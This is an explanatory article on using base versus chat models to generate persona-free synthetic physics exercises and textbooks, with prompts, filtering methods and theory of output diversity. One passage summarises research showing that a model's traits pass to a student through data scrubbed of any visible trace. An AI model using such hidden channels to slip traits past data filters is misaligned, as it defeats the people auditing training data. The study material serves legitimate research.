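# Base models and instruction-tuned models as generators of synthetic textbooks and exercises without an assistant persona

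## The two kinds of generator and the meaning of persona-free data

Synthetic training data is text that one language model, the generator, writes so that another, the student, can learn from it. Much of it is teaching material, such as textbook chapters, worked examples, programming exercises, and question sets with answers. The generator can be a base model, which has learned only to predict how documents continue, or an instruction-tuned model, also called a chat model, which is a base model trained further to follow requests, usually in the role of an assistant. Chat models write most synthetic textbooks today. They do what a prompt asks, but they have a recognisable voice and tend to repeat themselves. Base models produce more varied text and have no trained assistant voice, but they drift off the task and make more errors.

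### From next-token prediction to a chat assistant

Underneath, both kinds of model predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. During pretraining the model reads a very large collection of documents. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

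−Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

a sum that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow. To generate text, a program draws one token from the predicted distribution, appends it and repeats. Nothing in this procedure marks a question as something to answer. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page with recorded outputs, draws the practical consequence: a base model that receives the opening of a textbook chapter continues the chapter, and one that receives a list of quiz questions adds more questions.

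The page also shows what can happen when someone gives a base model a bare command. Its makers prompted Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small model from the French company Mistral, with "List three causes of World War I." The model produced a page from a homework-help website, complete with user numbers, timestamps from November 2013 and a line announcing one answer. The excerpt on the page doesn't include any causes of the war. The instruction-tuned version of the same model treats such prompts as requests and answers them, using headings, bold type and numbered lists that the prompts never mention. The contrast is real, but the setup exaggerates it somewhat. The makers ran both models at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks the most likely token and a base model easily falls into loops, and a bare command is about the worst way to get a list out of a base model.

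Post-training covers the stages between a base model and an instruction-tuned one. The first, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on demonstrations, each a request followed by a good response. According to the University of New Mexico page, the model then treats a prompt as an instruction, addresses its answer to the user and stops at a sensible point. In preference tuning, which comes next, human raters or another model pick the better of two responses. Training then makes the kind of response they picked more likely, either directly or through a separate reward model that predicts the raters' choices. The page attributes to this stage much of what people recognise as the assistant's manner, including the direct address, sympathetic phrases and hedging. Reinforcement learning, which is also used in the reward-model version of preference tuning, can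 replace raters with automatic checks, such as a program that rewards the model if its sum is right or its code runs.

The Allen Institute for AI published a checkpoint for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which shows roughly what each stage contributes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. It scored 81.7 after supervised fine-tuning, 82.0 after preference tuning and 85.8 after reinforcement learning, so most of its ability to follow instructions was present after the first stage. Preference tuning adds improvements that are harder to get by imitation. In a development run for the team's reasoning model, further fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. When the team paired those answers with bad ones from a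 much weaker model and trained on the preference between them, the average rose to 72.9.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes an influential view that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, while post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of a response. If so, a base model already has the knowledge to write a chapter on linear algebra and lacks only the training to produce one on request. Laubrock's experiments partly fit this view. Post-training left the models' internal representations of a text largely intact, but it changed how the models turned those representations into answers, sometimes improving the answers and sometimes making them worse.

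The training data for a recent base model may include many assistant-style exchanges. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into the middle phase of training for Olmo 3 Base to prepare it for post-training.

Finally, a chat model receives its prompt wrapped in a chat template. Hugging Face's documentation, *Chat templates*, explains that an application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. The template turns the list into a single string of tokens, with special markers around the turns, and usually ends it with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the string. Without that last marker, it may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they share a base model, and each performs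 much worse with the wrong set. The template matters for synthetic data because it cues the assistant role. Laubrock cites comparisons of model internals which suggest that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at these marker tokens, so a chat model is a somewhat different generator without its template.

### What synthetic textbooks and exercises are for

Ordinary web text is poor material for teaching a model. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined samples of public Python code and found files that depended on other files, long stretches of settings and boilerplate, and algorithms hidden in badly documented functions. They conjectured that a model would learn more from text that, like a good textbook, was "clear, self-contained, instructive, and balanced". They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, write just under a billion tokens of Python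 textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises. Each exercise was a short description of a function followed by the code that completes it. Phi-1, the 1.3-billion-parameter model they trained, solved 29% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of writing Python functions, after pretraining on filtered code and the textbooks. After fine-tuning on the exercises, it solved 50.6%.

The exercises closely resemble the test problems, which may explain part of that jump, although the team removed near-copies. The textbooks seem to have contributed less. For a 350-million-parameter model, filtering the web code raised the score from 12.19% to 17.68%, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.12%.

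The idea soon spread beyond code. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text, generated from 20,000 chosen topics to teach the successor model common sense and general knowledge. Such projects rest on the hypothesis, stated in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), that dense teaching text teaches reasoning, coding and factual recall with less computation than diffuse web text. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports gains from organising synthetic textbooks at the level of whole books, for use late in a base model's training.

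The first well-known dataset of this general kind came from a base model. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used the original GPT-3, which had no post-training, to generate instructions with matching answers. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, showed the model eight instructions at a time, had it write more, and ended with 52,445 instructions. They report that the same model "basically cannot follow human instructions at all", so it could write instructions that it could not carry out. Within months chat models had become cheap and good, and phi-1 used one. Cosmopedia, an open imitation of the phi datasets from 2024, did the same on a larger scale, using the instruction-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral. Hugging Face's *Smol Models Research* lists it at 25 billion tokens and 30 million samples of textbooks, blog posts and stories. By 2026 the choice of an instruction-tuned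 generator needed little defence. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) vary the prompt, the source text and the generator's size and family over more than a trillion generated tokens, but their framework specifies an instruction-tuned generator.

### What "persona-free" can mean

People who ask for synthetic data without an assistant persona may mean any of three things, and a dataset can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

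Wording is the most visible trace of an assistant persona. Assistant register is the typical style of a chat assistant, including greetings, offers of help, refusals, disclaimers, stock openings and closing summaries. It appears even in textbooks that contain no conversation. An explanation of discount rates in a Hugging Face copy of Cosmopedia begins "Hello there! Today, we are going to talk about", and a text in a copy of the related SmolLM corpus, also on Hugging Face, opens with "In today's ever-evolving world". Neither opening is conclusive evidence of the persona. Cosmopedia's prompts name a target audience, so a prompt for young readers may have called for the cheerful greeting, and people wrote about ever-changing worlds long before chat models did. To show that a phrase comes from the assistant, one has to compare its rate with the rate in similar human text.

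Some text also has an AI speaking about itself, as when a chemistry chapter is written in the first person and the narrator mentions being a language model with a knowledge cutoff. This can happen in otherwise plain prose, and chatty prose can avoid it. A chapter about how language models work is acceptable if the narrator doesn't claim to be one. According to Anthropic's "Persona Selection Model", as summarised in the forum post *frontier ai shops should be filtering and generating ai*, pretraining teaches a model a wide range of characters, and post-training selects and refines the one called the Assistant. On that account, one reason to care about passages in which an AI describes itself is that they are examples of a character the student could later take on. The account is a hypothesis, and a few stray sentences in a billion tokens may have very little effect.

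A model can also pass on traits that no reader could find in its data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, prompted a model to prefer owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the numbers. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Code and mathematical reasoning also carried traits, even after filters had removed every visible reference to the traits. The effect appeared only when the two models had the same base model or closely matched ones. A proof in the paper suggests a reason for this. If teacher and student start from the same parameters and the teacher takes a small training step, imitating the teacher's output on any subject pushes the student in a similar direction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*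 (2026) disputes how general the effect is and ties it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

For synthetic textbooks, this would make it matter more whether the student and the generator share a base model than how the text is worded. A student that starts from the generator's own base model could pick up assistant traits even from text that shows no trace of an assistant, while one that starts from random parameters, as phi-1 did, should be much less likely to. A base model that generates text for a copy of itself has no assistant training to pass on.

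Whether to keep a human author's voice is a separate question, and users disagree on it. Niklaus and colleagues compare rewriting prompts, including one for improving a web document while keeping its original author's voice and another for paraphrasing it in the formal English of Wikipedia. Users who want variety will prefer the first, and those who want a neutral reference text will prefer the second. Without guidance, a base model produces many human voices, as in the homework-help page about the First World War, which has no trace of an assistant.

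### Why anyone wants it, and what it might cost

The most practical reason to use persona-free data is to train a student model for a narrow technical job. A model that completes Python functions inside an editor doesn't need greetings or offers of further help, but it may learn to reproduce them if they appear in its training text. A developer who plans to do its own post-training may also prefer to start from a model that has not already absorbed another company's assistant persona. Some writers on AI safety imagine technical systems that learn from data containing little about people or AI, and a textbook that occasionally slips into an assistant's voice would undermine that plan. All of this depends on whether leaving something out of the data shapes the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers some support, at least for capabilities. Removing selected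 tokens from pretraining text weakened unwanted abilities and did less damage to wanted ones than removing whole documents. It is less clear whether filtering can also keep out a manner of speaking.

The drawback of a base model is the quality of what it writes. For *Self-Instruct*, one author checked 200 of the items GPT-3 generated and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and only 54% of the items were sound in every part. Automatic filters had already removed the obvious failures. The yield, meaning the share of generated items that survives quality filtering, would have been far lower under a strict check. GPT-3 is an old model, and a current base model should do better.

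Chat models have weaknesses too. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that simply asking a model for a coding textbook gives a "very homogeneous and redundant dataset", so they had to vary topics, audiences and function names. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025), which describes a Chinese counterpart to Cosmopedia, reports that ordinary chat models kept returning something like an abstract or an outline however much detail the prompt demanded, so the team switched to a model tuned for long texts.

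*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai et al., 2024) defines quality as how correct and noise-free the data are for a target task, and diversity as how wide a range the data cover and how much the examples differ from one another. In the survey, quality mostly helps a student model on tasks like those it trained on, diversity mostly helps it on unfamiliar tasks, and improving one often reduces the other. If a base model writes a more varied set of exercises than a chat model but gets half of them wrong, its advantage depends on whether the exercises left after filtering still cover a wider range than a chat model could for the same money, given well-varied prompts. If a chat model has to repair the drafts, it also matters how much of the assistant persona the repairs reintroduce.

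## How each kind of model is made to write an exercise or a chapter

Suppose a developer needs thousands of school physics exercises on forces and motion, each with a short solution and a final answer that a program can read. An acceptable item might look like this:

> Problem: A sledge of mass 12 kg slides across level ice at 6.0 m/s. Friction exerts a steady force of 9.0 N on it. How far does it travel before it stops?
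>
> Solution: The deceleration is 9.0 / 12 = 0.75 m/s². From v² = 2ad, the distance is 6.0² / (2 × 0.75) = 24 m.
>
> Answer: 24 m

To get an exercise or chapter from a base model, a developer can show it finished exercises and let it write the next one (few-shot prompting), or give it the opening of a textbook and let it continue (document continuation). With a chat model, the developer can simply ask for the exercise or chapter.

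### Few-shot prompting of a base model

A few-shot prompt for exercises of this kind could read:

```
Here are several exercises from a school physics course. Each has
a short solution, with the numerical answer on the last line.

EXERCISE START
Problem: A cyclist riding at 8.0 m/s brakes evenly and stops after
16 m. Find the deceleration.
Solution: From v² = 2ad, a = 8.0² / (2 × 16) = 2.0 m/s².
Answer: 2.0 m/s²
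EXERCISE END

EXERCISE START
Problem: A stone drops from rest off a bridge 20 m above a river.
How long does it fall? Take g = 10 m/s².
Solution: From d = ½gt², t = √(2 × 20 / 10) = 2.0 s.
Answer: 2.0 s
EXERCISE END

EXERCISE START
Problem: A rope pulls a 3.0 kg box along a level floor with a force
of 15 N. Friction is 6.0 N. Find the acceleration.
Solution: The net force is 9.0 N, so a = 9.0 / 3.0 = 3.0 m/s².
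Answer: 3.0 m/s²
EXERCISE END

EXERCISE START
Problem:
```

The prompt's first line describes a worksheet. Three finished exercises follow, and the last marker makes a fourth the most likely continuation, without any request for one. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) used much the same layout for school mathematics, also with three examples. *EPSVEC* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put tags around fixed examples and described them all as human-written, presumably to steer the model away from machine-made text.

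Using the same examples in every prompt keeps the format consistent, while changing them from call to call widens the range of subjects. For each call, Wang and colleagues drew six hand-written instructions and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier. They also found that when GPT-3 wrote the input of a classification task before the label, its inputs tended to fit one label. For a task on detecting grammar errors, for instance, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. They therefore had it write the label first. A developer who wants a balanced set of true-or-false physics questions can likewise have the model write the answer before the question.

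The temperature sets how often the model departs from its most likely tokens. Zhu and colleagues ran their base models at 0.7. Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who generated film reviews and similar texts, found that low temperatures gave repetitive text and very high ones gave text that didn't fit the task. They settled on 1.6 for the base model Llama 3.1 8B. But when they tested a rival method that removes the usual limits on unlikely tokens, the same model produced gibberish above 1.0. The right temperature therefore depends on the other sampling settings. It also depends on the material. A stray token does more harm in arithmetic than in a film review, so it can help to sample a problem at a higher temperature than its solution. *Learn Less, Evolve More* (2026), a paper on self-improving models, uses 1.0 for questions and 0.75 for solutions.

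A base model that has finished one exercise usually starts another, because it continues the pattern of the document. Wang and colleagues write that GPT-3 "does not know when to stop generation". The program therefore stops the model at the first EXERCISE END, or after a few hundred tokens if the marker never appears. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) cuts the text at "Q:", "A:" or a blank line. A blank line would be a poor choice for physics, where a solution may run to two paragraphs. After the cut, the program splits the text at its labels and discards any item that is missing one.

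What comes out may look like this (an illustration):

> Problem: A sledge of mass 12 kg slides across level ice at 6.0 m/s. Friction on it is 9.0 N. How far does it travel before it stops?
>
> Solution: a = 9.0 / 12 = 0.75 m/s², so d = 6.0 / 0.75 = 8.0 m.
>
> Answer: 8.0 m

The problem is sound and the format is right, but 6.0 / 0.75 is the stopping time in seconds. Zhu and colleagues show a similar case, in which Llama-3.1-70B-Base wrote a word problem and then solved it incorrectly. The easiest fix is to keep the problem and discard the solution. A stronger model can then solve the problem again, or a refiner (an instruction-tuned model that rewrites drafts) can correct the whole item.

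Copying is harder to spot. The next problem about a sledge may well reuse the cyclist's speed of 8.0 m/s and stopping distance of 16 m. On coding questions, Zhu and colleagues found that the base model repeated phrases from the examples so often that its output became less varied than the chat model's. To catch this, the program has to compare each new item with the examples in the prompt as well as with earlier output. Rotating the examples also helps. If the output departs from the format, for example by omitting units or adding a forum-style comment after the answer, the usual remedy is to make the examples more uniform and discard any output that still fails to parse.

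### Document continuation from a title and a heading

For a chapter, the developer writes the first lines of a book that doesn't exist:

```
MECHANICS FOR SCHOOLS
A First Course with Worked Problems

Chapter 4
Friction and Stopping Distance

A body that slides over level ground loses speed at a steady rate. In this chapter we learn to predict how far it travels before it stops.

4.1 The force of friction
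```

The two sentences of body text matter because a title and a chapter heading also appear in library catalogues, shop pages and tables of contents. A base model given only the title and heading may go on to list Chapters 5 to 12. The opening should end exactly where the wanted text begins. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, prompted base models this way to imitate people in conversation, supplying the transcript so far and the next speaker's label, with no instruction. Others have used the openings of real web pages, at much larger scale.

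To get the sledge exercise from the same book, the developer replaces the last heading with "Worked Example 4.3" and perhaps the words "A sledge of mass". A possible continuation (an illustration) is:

> A sledge of mass 12 kg is moving at 6.0 m/s when it reaches a level stretch of ice, where friction opposes its motion with a force of 9.0 N. Find the distance it covers before coming to rest. We first find the retardation, which is 9.0 / 12 = 0.75 m/s². Then, as in Fig. 4.2, …

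The generated text has no labels to split on, and it can refer to figures that don't exist, such as "Fig. 4.2". Wang and colleagues removed instructions containing words such as "image", "picture" and "graph", and the same crude filter works here. The heading also affects the output. Textbooks often print only the problems under "Exercises" and put the answers at the back of the book, whereas "Worked Example" calls for a solution.

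The program can stop at the next chapter or section heading, or at a length limit, and trim the text back to the end of the last complete paragraph. In a long continuation, a wrong formula in section 4.1 becomes part of the prompt for section 4.2, and the model is likely to stay consistent with it. It is safer to generate one section at a time, check it, and resample if necessary before adding the next heading. The temperature trade-off is the same as before, except that a chapter's length gives the model far more opportunity to start repeating itself or drift off topic.

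### A request to a chat model

A chat model can receive the specification directly:

```
Write one exercise on friction and stopping distance for
15-year-old students. The solution should take at most three lines.
Use exactly these fields:
Problem: (text)
Solution: (working)
Answer: (number and unit)
Provide only these fields. Begin with the word "Problem".
```

The chat template often adds a standing system message to the request. The templates printed in *Dropping the Anchor* (2026) for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 both begin by describing the model as a helpful assistant. The prompt in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses the phrase "an advanced AI assistant". A developer who wants no assistant persona in the data can delete such lines or replace them with a plain description of the task.

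Instruction-tuned models stop on their own because post-training has taught them to emit an end-of-turn marker. Developers do not have to supply examples, although many do. To offset these models' narrower output, Zhu and colleagues used the highest temperatures at which the text stayed coherent, generally 1.0 for the Llama chat models and 1.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

To make the output easy to parse, developers ask for labelled fields, a data format such as JSON, or a final answer inside a box command, as in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025). Chat models usually produce the requested format, but newer models aren't always better at this. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash produced a thousand examples for 45 cents, after the team had thrown out invalid JSON, but that the later Gemini 2.5 Flash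 could not reliably write valid JSON.

The familiar faults are of another kind (an illustration):

> Certainly! Here's an engaging exercise on friction:
>
> Problem: A 10 kg box slides across a rough floor at 4.0 m/s. The friction force is 20 N. How far does it travel before it stops?
>
> Solution: Great question! Let's break it down. The deceleration is 20 / 10 = 2.0 m/s², so the distance is 4.0² / (2 × 2.0) = 4.0 m.
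>
> Answer: 4.0 m
>
> Let me know if you'd like another one!

The physics is correct. A parser that keeps only the three fields removes the greeting and the closing offer, but "Great question!" remains because it is inside the solution. Instructions such as "provide only" make these phrases less common but don't eliminate them, so it is still worth searching the fields for stock phrases. Words from the request can also appear in the text. Kang and colleagues gave a chat model a private list of travel wishes and had it play a tourist. It answered a simple greeting by asking for outdoor seating, while the base model replied that it was doing great. Similarly, a request that mentions 15-year-olds may produce a problem about a 15-year-old.

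A model given the same request a thousand times tends to return many exercises about boxes on rough floors. To get more variety, the developer can put earlier outputs into the prompt and ask for something different, request a batch in a single reply, or assign the model a character. Zhu and colleagues report that assigning characters mostly changed the flavour text of mathematics problems. A nurse and a sailor may get different boxes but the same calculation. Varying the physics is more useful. The developer can list options for which quantity is unknown, whether the surface slopes and how many steps the solution needs, then draw a new combination for each call. If the developer requests batches, the program should count the exercises it receives. *STILTS-NLI* (2026), which describes a plain-language interface to a data-processing tool, reports that the prompts always asked for an exact number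 of examples but the model returned only roughly that many.

### Removing duplicates and checking answers

The output of all three procedures needs the same checks. The common test for duplicates is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual score is 2L / (m + n). Wang and colleagues kept an instruction only if it scored below 0.7 against every earlier one, and *SeRL* (2025), a method for training models on problems they generate, uses the same threshold.

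Changing the numbers in "A sledge of mass 12 kg slides across level ice at 6.0 m/s" to 15 and 5.0 leaves 11 of 13 words in place. The copy scores 0.85, and the filter removes it. "A crate with a 12 kg mass moves over a flat floor at 6.0 m/s" poses the same problem with the same numbers, but it scores only 0.43 and passes. The test works well for a base model that copies its examples, but much less well for a chat model that keeps rewording one idea. Catching those rewordings requires comparing meanings.

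A calculator or a short program can check simple answers. Otherwise, the standard check is to have a model solve the problem several times and see whether the results agree, as in the self-consistency filter of *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025). If six of eight attempts at the sledge problem give 24 m, the draft's 8.0 m is probably wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, since a model can make the same mistake every time. *SeRL* also discards problems on which nearly all attempts agree, because they are too easy to train on, but a beginners' textbook needs easy problems.

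If a chat model writes the corrected solution, part of the item is now chat-model text. The developer can avoid this by letting the chat model only accept or reject drafts. Kang and colleagues had a chat model choose among base-model drafts and return its choice word for word, to keep assistant style out. For exercises, the chat model also needs to check whether the solution is correct. Banayeeanzade and colleagues rejected drafts using a small chat model that scored the writing and was told to ignore factual accuracy. That was reasonable for film reviews, but it would miss the 8.0 m error in the sledge exercise.

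### How the examples set the register

A base model can pick up an assistant's voice from its prompt. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) showed that about a thousand tokens are enough. Their method, URIAL, used them for a description of an AI assistant and three sample answers, placed before each question. The sample answers open with "Hi!" or "Hello!". One ends by asking whether the user would like to know anything else, and another is a polite refusal.

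With this prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 out of 5, against 4.44 for its instruction-tuned version. OpenAI's chat models scored the answers, and one criterion was an engaging tone, so answers scored higher partly for sounding like an assistant. Comparing prompts is more useful here. With restyled examples instead of plain ones, Llama-2-7B's average answer grew from 87 words to 200, and its score rose from 3.18 to 4.33.

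Lin and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model token by token. They took answers from Llama-2-7B's chat version and checked how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked the same token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and they clustered near the beginning of answers. The two models could still write different answers unaided, because the base model was given the chat model's preceding words at every position. The results suggest that a few opening words can decide the register of the rest of an answer.

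A base model prompted with URIAL therefore still shows an assistant persona in its wording. The same can happen by accident when a developer has a chat model draft the three physics examples. Examples from human textbooks avoid this, and neutral labels such as "Problem" and "Solution" are safer than labels that suggest a user talking to an assistant.

### What each procedure can control

| | Few-shot base model | Document continuation | Request to a chat model |
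|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Follows the range of the examples; a topic line in each one allows a specific choice | Headings suggest it, but the text may wander | Follows the stated topic; unstated details fall back on favourites |
| Level | Imitates the examples | Implied by title and opening prose | The developer can state it, but the model may misjudge it |
| Length | Close to that of the examples | Little control beyond a cut-off | Roughly as requested |
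| Format | Usually imitated, with some drift | Weak, apart from headings | Usually followed, with extra text around it |

The topic line is the most useful addition to the few-shot prompt. If each example begins with a line such as "Topic: free fall", the prompt can end with "Topic: friction and stopping distance" and an empty problem field for the model to fill in. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a label this way to choose between positive and negative reviews.

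None of these prompts guarantees that the output will have the requested length, format or level. With either kind of model, software can enforce length with a token limit and format by blocking every token that would break a fixed pattern. Level is the hardest to enforce. *Learn Less, Evolve More* prompts the model for questions that are "strictly harder" than the examples, but a person or another model has to try solving them to check that they are.

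## Why theory predicts a trade-off

A base model's variety and its errors both come from pretraining, which fits the model to text by millions of people, many of whom were careless, mistaken or writing about something else. Post-training then shifts probability towards the outputs that raters, checkers or teachers prefer. Under fairly simple assumptions, this shift makes the model's output both more reliable and less varied.

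### A base model as a mixture of authors

Kang and colleagues describe the distribution that a base model approximates as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

Here c is the text so far, u is what comes next, and z is everything about the author that the text leaves unstated, such as knowledge, mood and purpose. The equation amounts to picking an author who might have written c and letting that author continue. After the heading "Exercises on friction", the author might be a textbook writer, a teacher typing a worksheet in a hurry or a pupil asking for help on a forum.

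The pretraining loss pushes the model towards this mixture. Averaged over the corpus, the loss equals the entropy of the corpus, which training can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(p_corpus ‖ p_model) = Σ p_corpus log(p_corpus / p_model).

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for something in the corpus approaches zero. The model therefore has to give some probability to rare approaches and unusual phrasings, as well as to mistakes. If one in ten friction solutions in the corpus confuses mass with weight, an ideal base model makes the same mistake one time in ten, unless the prompt suggests a more careful author.

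Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy version of this situation. Equal numbers of three kinds of author wrote an imaginary encyclopedia. Some believed one set of facts, some believed a different set, and some believed both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of the articles without author labels. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted the first set of beliefs, 33% fitted the second, and 36% could only have come from the authors who believed both. The network had therefore reproduced the mix of authors, including the unreliable ones. It had also learned to distinguish them, since a simple classifier could identify the author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one consistent kind of author, 89% of its output fitted that author.

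### How examples and openings narrow the mixture

Few-shot prompting and document continuation both work by changing p(z | c). Suppose that after a bare heading, a forum pupil is nine times as likely as a textbook author, and that the textbook author is ten times as likely as the pupil to write each finished exercise in the prompt. One exercise brings the odds to 10 to 9 in the textbook author's favour. Three exercises bring them to 1,000 to 9, a probability of about 99%.

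Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this kind in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their setting, each pretraining document follows a hidden concept, and the model has learned the distribution of documents exactly. As the number of examples in the prompt grows, every concept except the one behind the examples drops out of the integral, provided the examples distinguish that concept clearly enough from the others. Longer examples also help, because both the wording of a problem and its answer carry information about the concept. The proof assumes that the separator between examples doesn't strongly favour any one concept, which is a theoretical reason to prefer neutral labels.

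A document opening supplies the same kind of evidence through its title, numbering and prose. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models on story writing. Given only a writing prompt, the base models often produced repetitive text or something that wasn't a story, so the study added the first 20 tokens of a human story.

The mixture account also explains drift. A base model doesn't start with a fixed author, and each sampled token adds evidence about who is writing. Andreas gives the example of a sentence beginning "The best evidence that rutabegas are". If the model samples "sentient" next, a plausible continuation has to come from someone who believes they are. A stray username in a physics chapter can have a similar effect on the following page.

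Real models follow this account only roughly, so the mixture equation is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the proof by Xie and colleagues doesn't extend to arbitrary prompts in natural language, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the evidence for a persona as growing more slowly than the number of examples, so a third exercise would add less than the first.

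Narrowing the author also narrows the output, but only for as long as the prompt lasts. Post-training changes the model itself.

### What reward training does to the probabilities

Suppose a developer trains a model to maximise a reward r(x), such as a rating of each output x, and nothing else. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model then produces only the highest-scoring output, or a few outputs if several tie. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. Training then maximises

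E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This follows because the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π matches π*. Direct preference optimisation, the form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model, aims at the same optimum.

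Take a base model that writes four types of friction exercise, and set β to 0.25. The numbers are invented.

| Exercise type | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance on level ground | 0.40 | 1 | 54.6 | 0.897 |
| Friction force from a known stopping distance | 0.30 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.091 |
| Stopping distance on a slope | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.008 |
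| Unsolvable problem with a quantity missing | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 |

The exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p log p), gives the effective number of types. It would be 4 if all four types were equally common and 1 if only one appeared. Here it falls from about 3.6 to about 1.5. In a batch of a thousand exercises, unsolvable problems fall from 100 to about 4, but slope problems, which are sound, also fall from 200 to about 8. The effective number would be 2.9 with β at 1 and barely above 1 with β at 0.1.

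Researchers disagree about how much protection the penalty offers. According to Korbak and colleagues, it explains why tuned models keep much of the original's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every output a non-zero probability if the starting model does, and concludes that collapse can't occur. But *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the optimum can itself be narrow, because a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With a penalty weight β of 0.001, the model effectively has a single solution left. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to the reward objective, with the penalty only opposing it. These mathematical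 results are compatible, but a non-zero probability is a weak guarantee for someone generating data. In the table, slope problems keep a non-zero probability, yet only eight of a thousand exercises are slope problems.

### Few teachers and one template

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model without any reward, because it trains the model to match the distribution of the demonstrations. If the demonstrations come from two teacher models, the model learns to imitate a mixture of two authors instead of millions. Suppose the teachers write level-ground exercises 70% of the time, force exercises 30% of the time and nothing else. A model that imitates them perfectly produces an effective 1.8 types of exercise. Reward training usually starts from the fine-tuned model, so the KL penalty keeps the model close to this narrower distribution. With the same rewards and β as before, the effective number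 falls to about 1.2, and no choice of β brings the slope problems back.

Olmo 3 provides a rough check. The reasoning version learned from the traces of two teachers, while the Instruct version learned from a wider set of sources. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that after supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning version kept less of the base model's diversity than the Instruct version did. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned reasoning model and the two datasets differ in other ways.

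Fixed chat templates can narrow the output further. A template accompanies nearly every post-training example, so its markers become very strong evidence for one speaker in the mixture equation. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same instructions with and without the template. Across nine tasks, the template lowered diversity in 41 of 45 comparisons. In one test, they asked a model 1,024 times for a random news item. The items covered sport, health, politics and other topics without the template, but were mostly about science with it.

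The team then removed the template in steps. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the lost diversity. Giving the instruction without any template recovered the most. With the template, the model's next-token distribution had lower entropy, particularly near the start of an answer, which suggests that the range of likely answers narrows early. Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it.

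One result from Yun and colleagues is harder to explain as the effect of a learned cue. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model without chat formatting, its output stayed about as diverse as that of a template-trained model prompted without its template, even though plain instructions were the constant feature of its post-training and could have become the cue. Plain text may be a weaker cue because it also appears throughout the pretraining data. Their diversity scores also measure differences in meaning, not quality, so a rambling answer can count as variety.

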